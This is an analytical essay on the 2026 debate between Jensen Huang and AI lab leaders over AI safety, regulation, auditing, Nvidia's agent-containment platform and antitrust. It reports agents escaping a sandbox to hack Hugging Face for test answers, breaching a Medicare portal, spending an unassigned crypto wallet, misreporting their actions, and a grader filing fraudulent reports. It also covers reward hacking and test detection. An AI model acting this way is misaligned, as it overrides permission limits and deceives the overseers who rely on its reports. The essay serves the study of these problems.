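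Engineers invented much of what the law later required. Nils Bohlin designed the modern three-point seat belt for Volvo in 1959, and Volvo let other companies use the patent. American standards required cars to have belts from 1968, but only about 14 per cent of drivers wore one in 1983. States then began to fine people who didn't, and today about 90 per cent do. General Motors offered airbags in the mid-1970s but sold only about 10,000 cars with them. Airbags became universal after Congress made them compulsory in the 1990s.

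Charles Kahane, a statistician at the regulator, estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technology had saved about 613,000 American lives since 1960, more than half of them through seat belts. His total doesn't separate the lives saved by inventors from those saved by lawmakers, and probably nobody could. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that the standards had saved no lives at all, because drivers who felt protected took more risks. Later research has mostly found that this extra risk-taking has a smaller effect. The history therefore supports Huang's confidence that engineers can find solutions, but gives less support to the idea that companies will fit them, and customers will use them, without being told to.

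### Failures that people survive and notice

Engineers could learn from crashes because each one left nearly everybody else alive and was hard to overlook. Since 1975 the American government has recorded every fatal crash on public roads. Even so, people can miss a pattern for years. General Motors took about a decade to recall cars with an ignition switch that could cut the engine and disable the airbags, and its compensation fund linked 124 deaths to the fault.

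The comparison with cars works only if AI failures are also survivable and visible. If a failure can be final, a falling accident rate is much less reassuring. Between 1921 and 1966, driving in America became more than four times as safe per mile, but Americans drove about 17 times as far, so deaths nearly quadrupled, which a country can survive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI agents carry out 5 billion tasks a year and that each has a one-in-10-billion chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe. The chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39 per cent. If engineers then made every task ten times safer while use grew 17-fold, the yearly chance would rise to 57 per cent. Real tasks are not equally dangerous, and most are surely harmless, but the example shows how the total danger can grow even as the average task becomes safer.

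Huang's defenders can reasonably reply that large failures usually follow small ones, and that the small ones provide the evidence needed to prevent the large ones. Aviation is the best example. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it. In 1976, NASA started a confidential program through which crews from every airline can report near misses, and flying has since become very safe.

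The example supports the reply but also shows that it depends on companies sharing their near misses, because United kept the first one in-house and it saved nobody at TWA. Huang said at the All-In Summit that the labs should run themselves quietly, the way people used to build companies. Huxiu takes him to be defending the engineer's habit of keeping untested judgements in-house, not asking anybody to keep silent. That habit is sensible for half-formed theories about existential risk, but not for near misses.

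Engineers also sometimes have to get a design right on the first try, and Huang knows this from experience. Nvidia's first chip failed, the company shrank from more than a hundred people to a few dozen, and by 1997 it could not survive another failure. According to Huxiu, the team tested its next design in simulation and went straight to production. The chip worked and the company survived. Nvidia's engineers could rely on the simulation because they understood how circuits behave, but nobody has an equally reliable simulation of how an advanced AI will behave in the world.

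The worst case for the reply is an AI that behaves well while people can still stop it and badly once they can't, because it would produce no small failures to warn them. That is a hypothesis about future systems, and the clumsy agents that get caught today are some evidence against it for present ones. Developers already face a more ordinary problem, because training can hide a fault instead of fixing it. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an essay in which Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, explains how this happens. When a scoring program fails to notice that a model cheated, it rewards the model anyway, which makes such cheats more likely next time. Training of this kind therefore strengthens the cheats that graders miss, even as it removes the ones they catch.

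### The agents of 2026

The best-known failure happened in July, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, including one it never meant to release. It had turned off some of the safeguards its public products have. The models got out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution.

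Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion within days, and its staff used another AI model to reconstruct what had happened from more than 17,000 recorded events. The company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose model was responsible. OpenAI, whose security team had also spotted unusual activity, identified the model five days later. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal data and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models.

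One detail of Hugging Face's investigation favours Huang's belief in open models. The commercial AI systems the company tried first refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company used a freely available Chinese model instead.

In the Australian breach, on 19 June local time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to reach non-public data at a health agency. It then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information.

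Nobody noticed the breach until OpenAI found it while reviewing old activity after the Hugging Face incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI had documented the case by 12 August but did not tell the Australian agency until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for public tip-offs. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the message on the 11th. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these dates from documents tabled in parliament, which also show that the prime minister's office took nine days to hear of the breach. OpenAI has since accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

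By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. In another, a model used a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it to pay for something it needed. In its written reasoning, the model raised the question of permission, then called the money "effectively abandoned". It made the payment on 26 June, and OpenAI discovered it in September. Forlini also reports that an AI model used to grade other models' work did not consistently flag the hospital-data case. In the most recent case, on 6 October, a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports.

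The published list is almost certainly a small part of the total. *Nvidia says new tool can contain rogue AI agents* (Bomey, 2026) cites sources who say that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Many may be trivial, since the count covers any step that an outside evaluator would consider problematic.

The record supports Huang on survivability. None of these incidents came near an existential catastrophe, and the known damage was slight. The mechanism he relies on also worked, because one conspicuous failure prompted a review that found others. OpenAI says it then tightened its security, cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, improved its grading and extended its monitoring. A case from October shows that the problem persisted, though not that these repairs failed.

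The record on noticing failures is much worse. OpenAI took almost two months to find an intrusion into a government system, and might have taken longer if its models had not broken into a company with good monitoring first. The list may also be incomplete, because it can't include failures that nobody has noticed.

These cases also weaken Huang's view that the first part of safety is performance. A car that performs well takes its driver where she wants to go. The models that broke into Hugging Face also performed well, in that they pursued their task with great skill and persistence. Less capable models would have stayed in the test environment. Better performance can include a better grasp of what the user would object to, and in that sense Huang may still be right, but developers have to train for that grasp separately.

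In January, a government following Huang's distinction between actual and theoretical harm would also have had to class an agent that escapes from a test and attacks another company as theoretical. The breach at Hugging Face made that harm actual within the year. Hugging Face wrote that the breach matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting", and a reporter for Fortune (2026) compared the company's 23-page post-mortem to a "Sci-Fi novel".

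### Auditors for the labs

At the All-In Summit, Huang proposed that outsiders check the labs as accountants check companies. According to Huxiu, he reasoned that an auditor needs to be independent of a business, ask good questions and inspect its procedures, but doesn't need to understand it better than its finance chief. Huang wants several auditing bodies so that a lab would find it harder to buy or influence them all.

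This is probably the strongest part of his programme, and the people he criticises want something similar. On the day Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic promised lasting and deeper access to outside evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Altman said OpenAI would do much the same. OpenAI had already asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to assess how its models behaved in the Hugging Face breach.

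Having several auditors can also help estimate how many failures all of them missed, a benefit Huang did not mention. Biologists use a similar method to count fish in a lake. Suppose one auditor searches a lab's records and finds 20 serious incidents, a second independently finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second auditor found half of the first one's incidents, so she probably found about half of all incidents, which makes the total about 30. Together they found 25, so about five remain undiscovered. The method assumes that every incident is equally easy to find. An agent that covers its tracks would probably fool both auditors, and the true total would then be higher than the estimate.

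Financial auditing is also a warning. American law has required listed companies to publish audited accounts since the 1930s, but the companies choose and pay their auditors. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, and Andersen approved accounts that hid enormous debts. In 2002, after Enron collapsed, Congress created a body to inspect auditors. Having several firms doesn't guarantee independence either. Before the 2008 financial crisis, three large agencies competed to rate mortgage securities, and banks could choose whichever gave the highest ratings.

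Accountants have detailed rules for what counts as a profit or a debt, but there is no agreed measure of whether a frontier model is safe. Robotics is further along because industrial machines have established safety standards. This allows certifiers such as TÜV Rheinland and UL Solutions to recognise NVIDIA's inspection laboratory as part of their own certification process. An auditor of a frontier lab could at least check simpler things today, such as whether the lab keeps complete records of its agents' actions, how soon somebody reads them, and how long the lab takes to tell a victim.

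Huang has not said who would make a lab submit to an audit or act on a bad result. ABC News reports that he thinks individual companies should make sure their own models are safe to release. If a lab is free to ignore its auditors, Huang's proposal is more like consulting than financial auditing.

### Nvidia's safety platform

On 28 September Nvidia launched its own engineering answer, the Open Agent Safety Platform, which has two layers. The first, OpenShell, is free software that places an agent in an enclosed environment and controls which files, tools and networks it can use. According to Nvidia, it denies access by default, grants only the permissions that a stated task needs, and enforces them from outside the agent, where nothing the agent writes can change them. The second, Sentry, runs on a separate chip, watches what agents do and isolates any that try to leave their enclosure.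 Nvidia says it does this within milliseconds.

Nvidia says more than 100 organisations, including Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, were using the platform at its launch. *Nvidia releases AI safety software* (Nellis, 2026) lists Anthropic among the launch partners. However, Justin Boitano, the Nvidia vice-president who presented the platform, would not comment on whether Anthropic or OpenAI planned to use it to monitor their training runs (*Nvidia debuts system designed to stop AI agents from going awry*, The Straits Times, 2026).

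Boitano told reporters that "from what we know" the platform could have stopped the Hugging Face breach if frontier labs had used it early on when evaluating their models. That may be true, but no independent test of the claim seems to have been published. Hugging Face would not be a neutral judge, since Nvidia agreed in September to buy it for about $13 billion.

OpenAI's models escaped from an environment that the company had considered highly isolated, through a flaw that nobody had known about. Nvidia's second layer is meant for that situation, but it may also have flaws. Earlence Fernandes, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told the Associated Press that the platform was a "step in the right direction" and asked what a good security policy for it would be (Chan and D'Innocenzio 2026). The Medicare case shows how hard it is to write one. An agent researching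 medical spending has good reason to visit a public statistics page, so a rule about which sites it may visit would not have been enough.

An outside body could test the claim by building a sealed copy of the July test, including an imitation of Hugging Face, and running the same models in it with and without Nvidia's platform. Suppose the models escaped regularly without the platform and never in 30 runs with it. The testers could then be 95 per cent confident that the platform fails in less than about 10 per cent of runs, because a platform that failed 10 per cent of the time would have only about a 4 per cent chance of getting through 30 runs without an escape (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 runs, they would need about 3,000 runs without an escape. OpenAI's retrospective review covered billions of runs, so even one failure in 1,000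 would be far too many if agents tried to escape often.

### What the product concedes

Nvidia built the platform to control agents that try to exceed their authority. Its engineers designed it to detect an agent that creates other agents to get round a block. The company's announcement noted that some agents in the recent incidents had misreported what they did. The controls sit outside the agent because the designers do not trust training alone to make it obey. These controls act in milliseconds because people would be too slow, a problem Wiener described in 1960. Huang said in the launch announcement that society will realise AI's potential only "if we solve AI safety", which implies that nobody has solved it yet.

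Huang can want to contain AI agents without believing that AI will cause extinction. But the agents in the extinction warnings differ only in degree from the ones Nvidia wants to contain. Both pursue a goal by means their makers did not allow, and the ones in the warnings are better at it. Huang himself thinks a God AI could get round any policy, so containment would stop working somewhere between today's agents and that one. Engineers who build a bridge state how much weight it can bear, but Huang has not said how capable an agent Nvidia's platform could contain, or why nobody will build one that exceeds the limit. Without that, he has no engineering basis for calling the extreme case fiction.

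His rule about speed has the same gap. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* quotes a 16 September statement in which OpenAI said it did not believe the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Nine days later, OpenAI said it would pause the training of its most capable models. Huang could describe the pause as a company declining to go faster than it should, and Amodei could defend his slowdown in the same words. To settle whether a lab is going too fast, the rule would need a measurable limit, such as not training a more capable model until the lab can detect an escaped agent within a day.

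## What each side wants from government and stands to gain

Amodei and Huang both think AI companies should move no faster than is safe, but they ask governments for different things. Amodei wants laws that limit how quickly labs improve their models, and permission for rival labs to agree on a pace. Huang wants governments to enforce existing laws and leave most safety work to engineers and auditors. Either man's company could profit if he got his way. Huang has made the other side's interests part of his argument, so it is fair to examine his own.

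### From Coxon's resignation to the White House accord

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He had spent four months at Anthropic and the rest of his three years at OpenAI, although the headline places all three at "the lab". Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

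Coxon was more measured the next day, telling Mills (2026) in *Scoop* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also thought the labs sometimes had an "excessive paranoia" about one another and about China, which helped them justify pushing ahead. He said that models that can detect when somebody is testing them were once science fiction and are now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".

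The idea of slowing down already had support inside the labs. Fortune (2026) reported that in late July more than 1,200 employees, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary. Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. He was also alarmed by the breach at Hugging Face and feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

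His plan had three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, as Anthropic promised to do that day, so that they could check its training methods as well as its finished models. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, which he said would require government support. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, though such agreements would be difficult to verify. He did not ask anyone to stop training models. He thought an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

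Altman and Musk quickly agreed with him, according to CNA's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026). So did Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind.

On Monday 14 September, American technology shares slumped because investors feared that a slowdown would reduce spending. That morning, Trump phoned Huang on stage and said that opposition to AI helped people who did not want America to succeed, possibly meaning his political opponents or China. Stanciuc reported that Huang replied, "We're not going to let that happen, sir." The investor David Sacks, one of the summit's hosts, also advises Trump on AI.

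Five days later Trump announced an "AI Force", modelled on the Space Force, and an AI "czar". He did not name the czar or give a date for either, according to Hong. He wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS" on Truth Social, his social network, and promised not to stifle the industry's growth. Like Huang, he thinks existing criminal and civil law can deal with AI's problems.

On 29 September both sides signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei, Huang and Musk signed it, as did the chief executives of Google and Meta and the president of OpenAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control. A lab should monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. Huang had proposed outside auditors two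 weeks earlier, and Amodei had proposed outside evaluators two days before that, so either could claim credit for the third layer.

The accord imposes no legal duty, but Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. They had agreed on what a careful company does but not on whether the law should require it.

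### Proposed limits on capability

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five elements: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a controlled pace for the most capable models. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

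On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

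Any such agreement needs a measure of capability, and Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p*₁ to the word that actually comes first, *p*₂ to the next and so on up to *N* words, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*N*), with *n* = *N*.

If a model gives the right word a probability of 1/2 in one case and 1/8 in another, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it chose at random among four words each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a minimum that labs promise not to go below without stronger safeguards.

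Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is serious because rewarding a model for successful hacking can make it a better hacker without making it better at predicting text. A lab could therefore stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

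The choice of measure also affects which lab has to stop first. A lab that gets most of its models' ability from pretraining would reach a perplexity limit sooner than a lab that relies on reinforcement learning. Every lab therefore has a reason to prefer a measure that would restrain its rivals first. This is a good argument against leaving the choice to the labs.

### Rules to the labs' advantage

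The table sets out what three of the companies have asked for and how each could gain or lose by it.

| Company | What it wants from Washington | How it could gain | How it could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Laws on testing and pace, room for labs to coordinate, strict controls on chip exports | It keeps its lead at less expense, and Chinese rivals lack chips | Slower growth, and outsiders who can report its failures |
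| OpenAI | Agreed limits on capability, one national set of rules | A rival cannot pull further ahead, and compliance costs less | Later products, and a duty to prove its safeguards work |
| Nvidia | Enforcement of existing law, independent auditors, freedom to sell abroad | Labs keep buying more chips, and China becomes a larger market | A serious accident could bring harsher rules than the ones it opposed |

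In July Huang told Axios that some companies "hope that the government would be helpful in creating regulations to their advantage". Such regulatory capture does happen. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and have it designed mainly for their own benefit. Between 1950 and 1974, for example, the US Civil Aeronautics Board received 79 applications to start scheduled airlines and granted none.

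A safety law could protect the big labs less openly, because much of the cost of complying is the same for large and small companies. If testing and reporting cost $20 million a year, a lab with revenue of $50 billion, roughly the average for OpenAI and Anthropic in July, would spend 0.04 per cent of its revenue on them, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 40 per cent.

Lawmakers can avoid most of this by exempting small companies. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which Anthropic supported, places its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. Amodei has repeatedly asked legislators to spare smaller companies that do not work at the frontier, as Lawfare notes. But an exemption would not help a start-up that wants to reach the frontier, or one that depends on free models whose developers might stop publishing them, so Huang's worry about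 start-ups is most convincing in those two cases.

A slowdown could also help the companies that ask for it. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. If companies all slow down together, they keep their relative positions. Amodei presents this as a merit of his plan, saying labs would get time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company that is behind can gain too, if the leaders wait while it catches up. Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed the open letter that asked labs to pause.

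Karpf still agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and he wants somebody else to set the pace.

The American economist Bruce Yandle described a similar mixture of motives in 1983. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers welcomed the bans because they removed legal competition for a day. Similarly, some of an AI lab's employees may support a law on principle, while some of its investors may support it for profit. Evidence that Anthropic would profit from a law therefore does not show that its staff are insincere or that the law is bad.

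The labs also want different rules, so a common plot is less likely. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation. Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict state laws on AI.

### Relief from existing law

On CBS, Huang said that the labs were "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have". He was probably referring to antitrust law. Since 1890 the Sherman Act has prohibited competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. Two bakers who agree to bake less bread break the law, even if they believe that eating less bread would be good for their customers. Labs that agree to improve their models more slowly could also be breaking it.

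In his September essay, Amodei wrote that it would help if the government would mediate talks among the labs "or at least enable" them, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. He asked for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Felstead (2026) had already warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause.

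A safety agreement is hard to tell from a cartel by its effects. In a hypothetical case, two labs each spend $50 billion a year on training. If only one halves its spending, it falls behind and loses customers. If both do, neither falls behind and each saves $25 billion, while subscribers pay the same price for weaker models than they would otherwise have had. Researchers also get more time to make the models safe. The agreement would have all of these effects whatever the labs' reasons for signing it.

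Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to coordinate a slowdown, which would reduce the value of their subscriptions, and they want to represent other subscribers nationwide. They do not object to companies slowing down independently or asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

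Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. That could be a weakness, because the subscribers have to show that the companies made an agreement, and rivals can publicly share an opinion without making one. Still, the suit gives the labs an ordinary reason to want a waiver, since even a company that meant only to improve safety would prefer not to face a nationwide claim for damages.

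The request has little support. AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, and the Trump administration dismissed the attempt as an effort to keep out competitors, as the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* indicates. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

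The labs may not need an antitrust exemption to do much of what they say they want. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For example, companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a proposed plan. If labs insisted on a broad exemption when a narrower, supervised arrangement would do, that would be good evidence for Huang's suspicion. But an agreement on how to test models is probably easier to defend than one on how fast to improve them, and Amodei wants both.

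Huang is therefore right that labs have asked for relief from a law that protects their customers. But he also told CBS that "they're actually not asking for more laws", which was already untrue of Amodei. The September essay, published eight days before the interview aired, called on governments to require other frontier labs to accept embedded evaluators. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had complained that government acts too slowly on AI, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. His November proposals made clear that he wants more law.

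The charge fits OpenAI better. In March 2025 the company asked the White House for relief from the hundreds of AI bills that American states were considering. Huang took much the same position that December, telling reporters in Washington that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt. Trump signed an order against state AI laws later that month. Huang had already opposed state AI laws when he warned the public not to let anyone escape existing laws.

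### Fear as a sales pitch

Huang also argues that fear creates demand. He told the Goldman Sachs conference that cybersecurity companies were talking about danger because they were about to launch products. The incentive is real, since fear of attacks helps sell security products, but there had also been real incidents. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments, and such disclosures seem unlikely to help sell a model to a cautious bank. Nvidia launched its own security software eighteen days after Huang's remark.

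Sceptics similarly charge that companies talk about extinction to make their products seem all-powerful. In the leaked prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic sets out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warns investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu. Lawyers routinely fill a prospectus with everything that might go wrong, so that investors who lose money cannot complain that nobody told them. Although a reader could take Anthropic's warning as a boast, it would probably be there whether or not the company's executives believed it.

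Persuading officials that a product is dangerous can also cost its maker money. *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump* (Boak, 2026) reports that in June the Trump administration placed export controls on Anthropic's latest models, and the company shut off all public access to them. Anthropic's warnings may have had nothing to do with the controls, but a company that uses fear as marketing cannot choose how alarmed officials respond.

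OpenAI has given up something too, though less than it may seem, because it could still seek private funding. Altman said the company would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". At about the same time, it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion.

### What Nvidia stands to gain

Nvidia's interest in the dispute is easier to measure. In the example of the two labs, they save $50 billion that they would otherwise spend on chips, data centres and electricity, and much of it would have gone to Nvidia. The company's data-centre business takes in $89 billion a quarter and depends on labs continuing to buy more.

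Investors reacted on the first trading day after Amodei's essay, when Nvidia's shares fell by 3.4 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026). At the company's June value of roughly $5 trillion, the fall would have erased about $170 billion, including about $6 billion from Huang's own stake of about 3.5 per cent. The price recovers on other days, and Huang may be too rich to notice the loss, but few people have ever had so much money at stake in whether the public believes a warning.

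Nvidia's other large interest is selling to China, where it earned $17 billion, or 13 per cent of its revenue, in the financial year that ended in January 2025. In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require a licence to export the H20 there, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules. The company took a charge of $4.5 billion for inventory and orders it could no longer use. The government reversed the decision in July. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, in return for a quarter of the revenue from those sales.

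Huang estimated in August 2025 that China could be worth $50 billion a year to Nvidia if the company could offer competitive products there. That is about 14 per cent of Nvidia's current annualised data-centre revenue. Sales also depend on the Chinese government, which has at times discouraged companies from buying American chips.

Amodei takes the opposite position. In his November essay, he asks the United States to maintain export controls, and in January 2026 he compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The dispute began before the September warnings. In May 2025, after Anthropic wrote about smugglers who hid chips in false baby bumps and among live lobsters, Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales". When Huang questions the motives of people who warn about AI, those people include Amodei, who wants to close one of Nvidia's markets.

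Nvidia also owns part of the companies Huang criticises. It agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic in November 2025 and $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026. If regulation protected those labs from competition, Nvidia's stakes would become more valuable. But the two investments together come to less than half of one quarter's data-centre revenue, so Nvidia would probably lose more from a slowdown in chip sales than it gained as a shareholder. Axios reported that when critics said Nvidia was paying its own customers to buy its chips, Huang answered that the investments were small next to the revenue: "We put in one, and a hundred comes back in."

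None of this shows that Huang is insincere. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang is "talking his own book", meaning that his opinions favour his investments, but that he also seems to be a genuine optimist about technology. Someone whose company became the most valuable in the world because of AI would probably think well of the technology without pretending. Amodei could also say that his fears are sincere, since he co-wrote a paper on the safety problems of AI in 2016, five years before he helped to found Anthropic.

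### How much motive should count

A mechanic who says a car needs new brakes will earn money from fitting them. That is a reason to doubt him, but it does not change how worn the brake pads are, and a customer who can look at them doesn't have to trust him. Likewise, whether AI endangers humanity does not depend on who profits from saying so. Motive matters when a listener cannot check a claim and must decide how much to rely on the speaker.

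One way to judge how much weight to give a speaker's claim is to ask how much more likely the speaker would be to make it if it were true than if it were false. For example, a listener might think there is a 5 per cent chance that the danger from AI is serious. A lab chief who benefits from warning the public either way might have a 90 per cent chance of doing so if the danger were serious and a 60 per cent chance if it weren't. His warning should raise her estimate only to about 7 per cent. An employee who would lose money by speaking might have a 6 per cent chance of giving a warning if the danger were serious and a 2 per cent chance if it weren't. The employee's warning should raise her estimate from 5 to about 14 per cent.

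The same test applies to reassurance. Suppose Huang would dismiss the danger with 95 per cent probability if it were small and 85 per cent if it were serious. Hearing him dismiss it should then lower her estimate from 5 per cent to about 4.5. These numbers are invented, and an admirer of Huang would choose others. But Huang's reassurance is at least as predictable as Amodei's warning, and a statement gives little information when the speaker would probably make it either way.

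Much of the dispute can be judged without trusting anyone. A reader can dispute Carlsmith's premises without knowing who owns which shares, and the records from Hugging Face are evidence regardless of what OpenAI hoped to gain by investigating. Trust matters more for claims about what happens inside a lab, such as how often unreleased models behave well only because they detect that they are being tested. Outside evaluators would be more useful on those questions than speculation about motive, and both Huang and Amodei say they want such evaluators.

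### People with less to gain

Huang's charge of ulterior motives is weakest against people who lose by speaking out. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before they own any of their promised shares, and Coxon left after four. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, which might suggest another motive. But he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, and a slowdown would presumably lower the value of those shares. Other researchers have resigned over safety after years in the industry, probably with their shares secure.

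Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, took a larger risk when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition and let him keep the shares. Hubinger was still working for his employer when he said publicly that it had no plan, something a company preparing to sell shares would not normally ask its staff to say.

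Giving up money is good evidence that a person is sincere, but sincere people are often wrong. The labs also employ thousands of people, so a few would probably resign in alarm even if the danger were small, and they would get far more attention than colleagues who looked at the same models and stayed. Some of those colleagues are unworried, while others may be worried but waiting for their shares to vest. A confidential survey of the labs' staff, run by an outsider, would be more informative than the resignations or the silence of those who stay.

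Academics have less money at stake, though most have some interest. Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal, but he also founded LawZero, a non-profit that develops safer AI with about $30 million from donors who take the risks seriously. On the sceptical side, Narayanan and Kapoor don't sell chips as Huang does, and their book on exaggerated claims about AI gives them at most a modest interest in doubting more of them. Both sides therefore include people without a large financial stake. If the warnings were mainly a commercial strategy, they would probably be rarer among people with nothing to sell, such as most of the researchers in AI Impacts' survey.

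### Huang's influence on policy

Huang has direct access to President Trump. He told Boak that their relationship began with a dinner in 2025 at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida, and that Trump "calls me in the middle of the night" to talk about jobs, factories and national security. When Trump flew to China for a state visit, Air Force One stopped in Alaska to pick Huang up. Huang sat beside the president at the signing of the accord in September.

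The clearest evidence that Trump acts on Huang's advice, rather than just hearing it, comes from a decision unrelated to AI. In October 2025 Trump called off a planned deployment of federal forces to San Francisco, and in explaining why, he named Huang among the people who had phoned him about the city.

Huang may have influenced policy on chip exports. He met Trump in July 2025, and within days the government decided to allow sales of the H20. But Sacks also favoured selling chips to China, and the administration was negotiating over trade with Beijing at the time, so the decision might have been the same without Huang. Nvidia also doesn't always get what it wants. The same administration had blocked the H20 three months earlier, it takes a share of the H200's revenue, and this summer the Commerce Department was investigating possible violations of the export rules on Nvidia's Blackwell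 chips.

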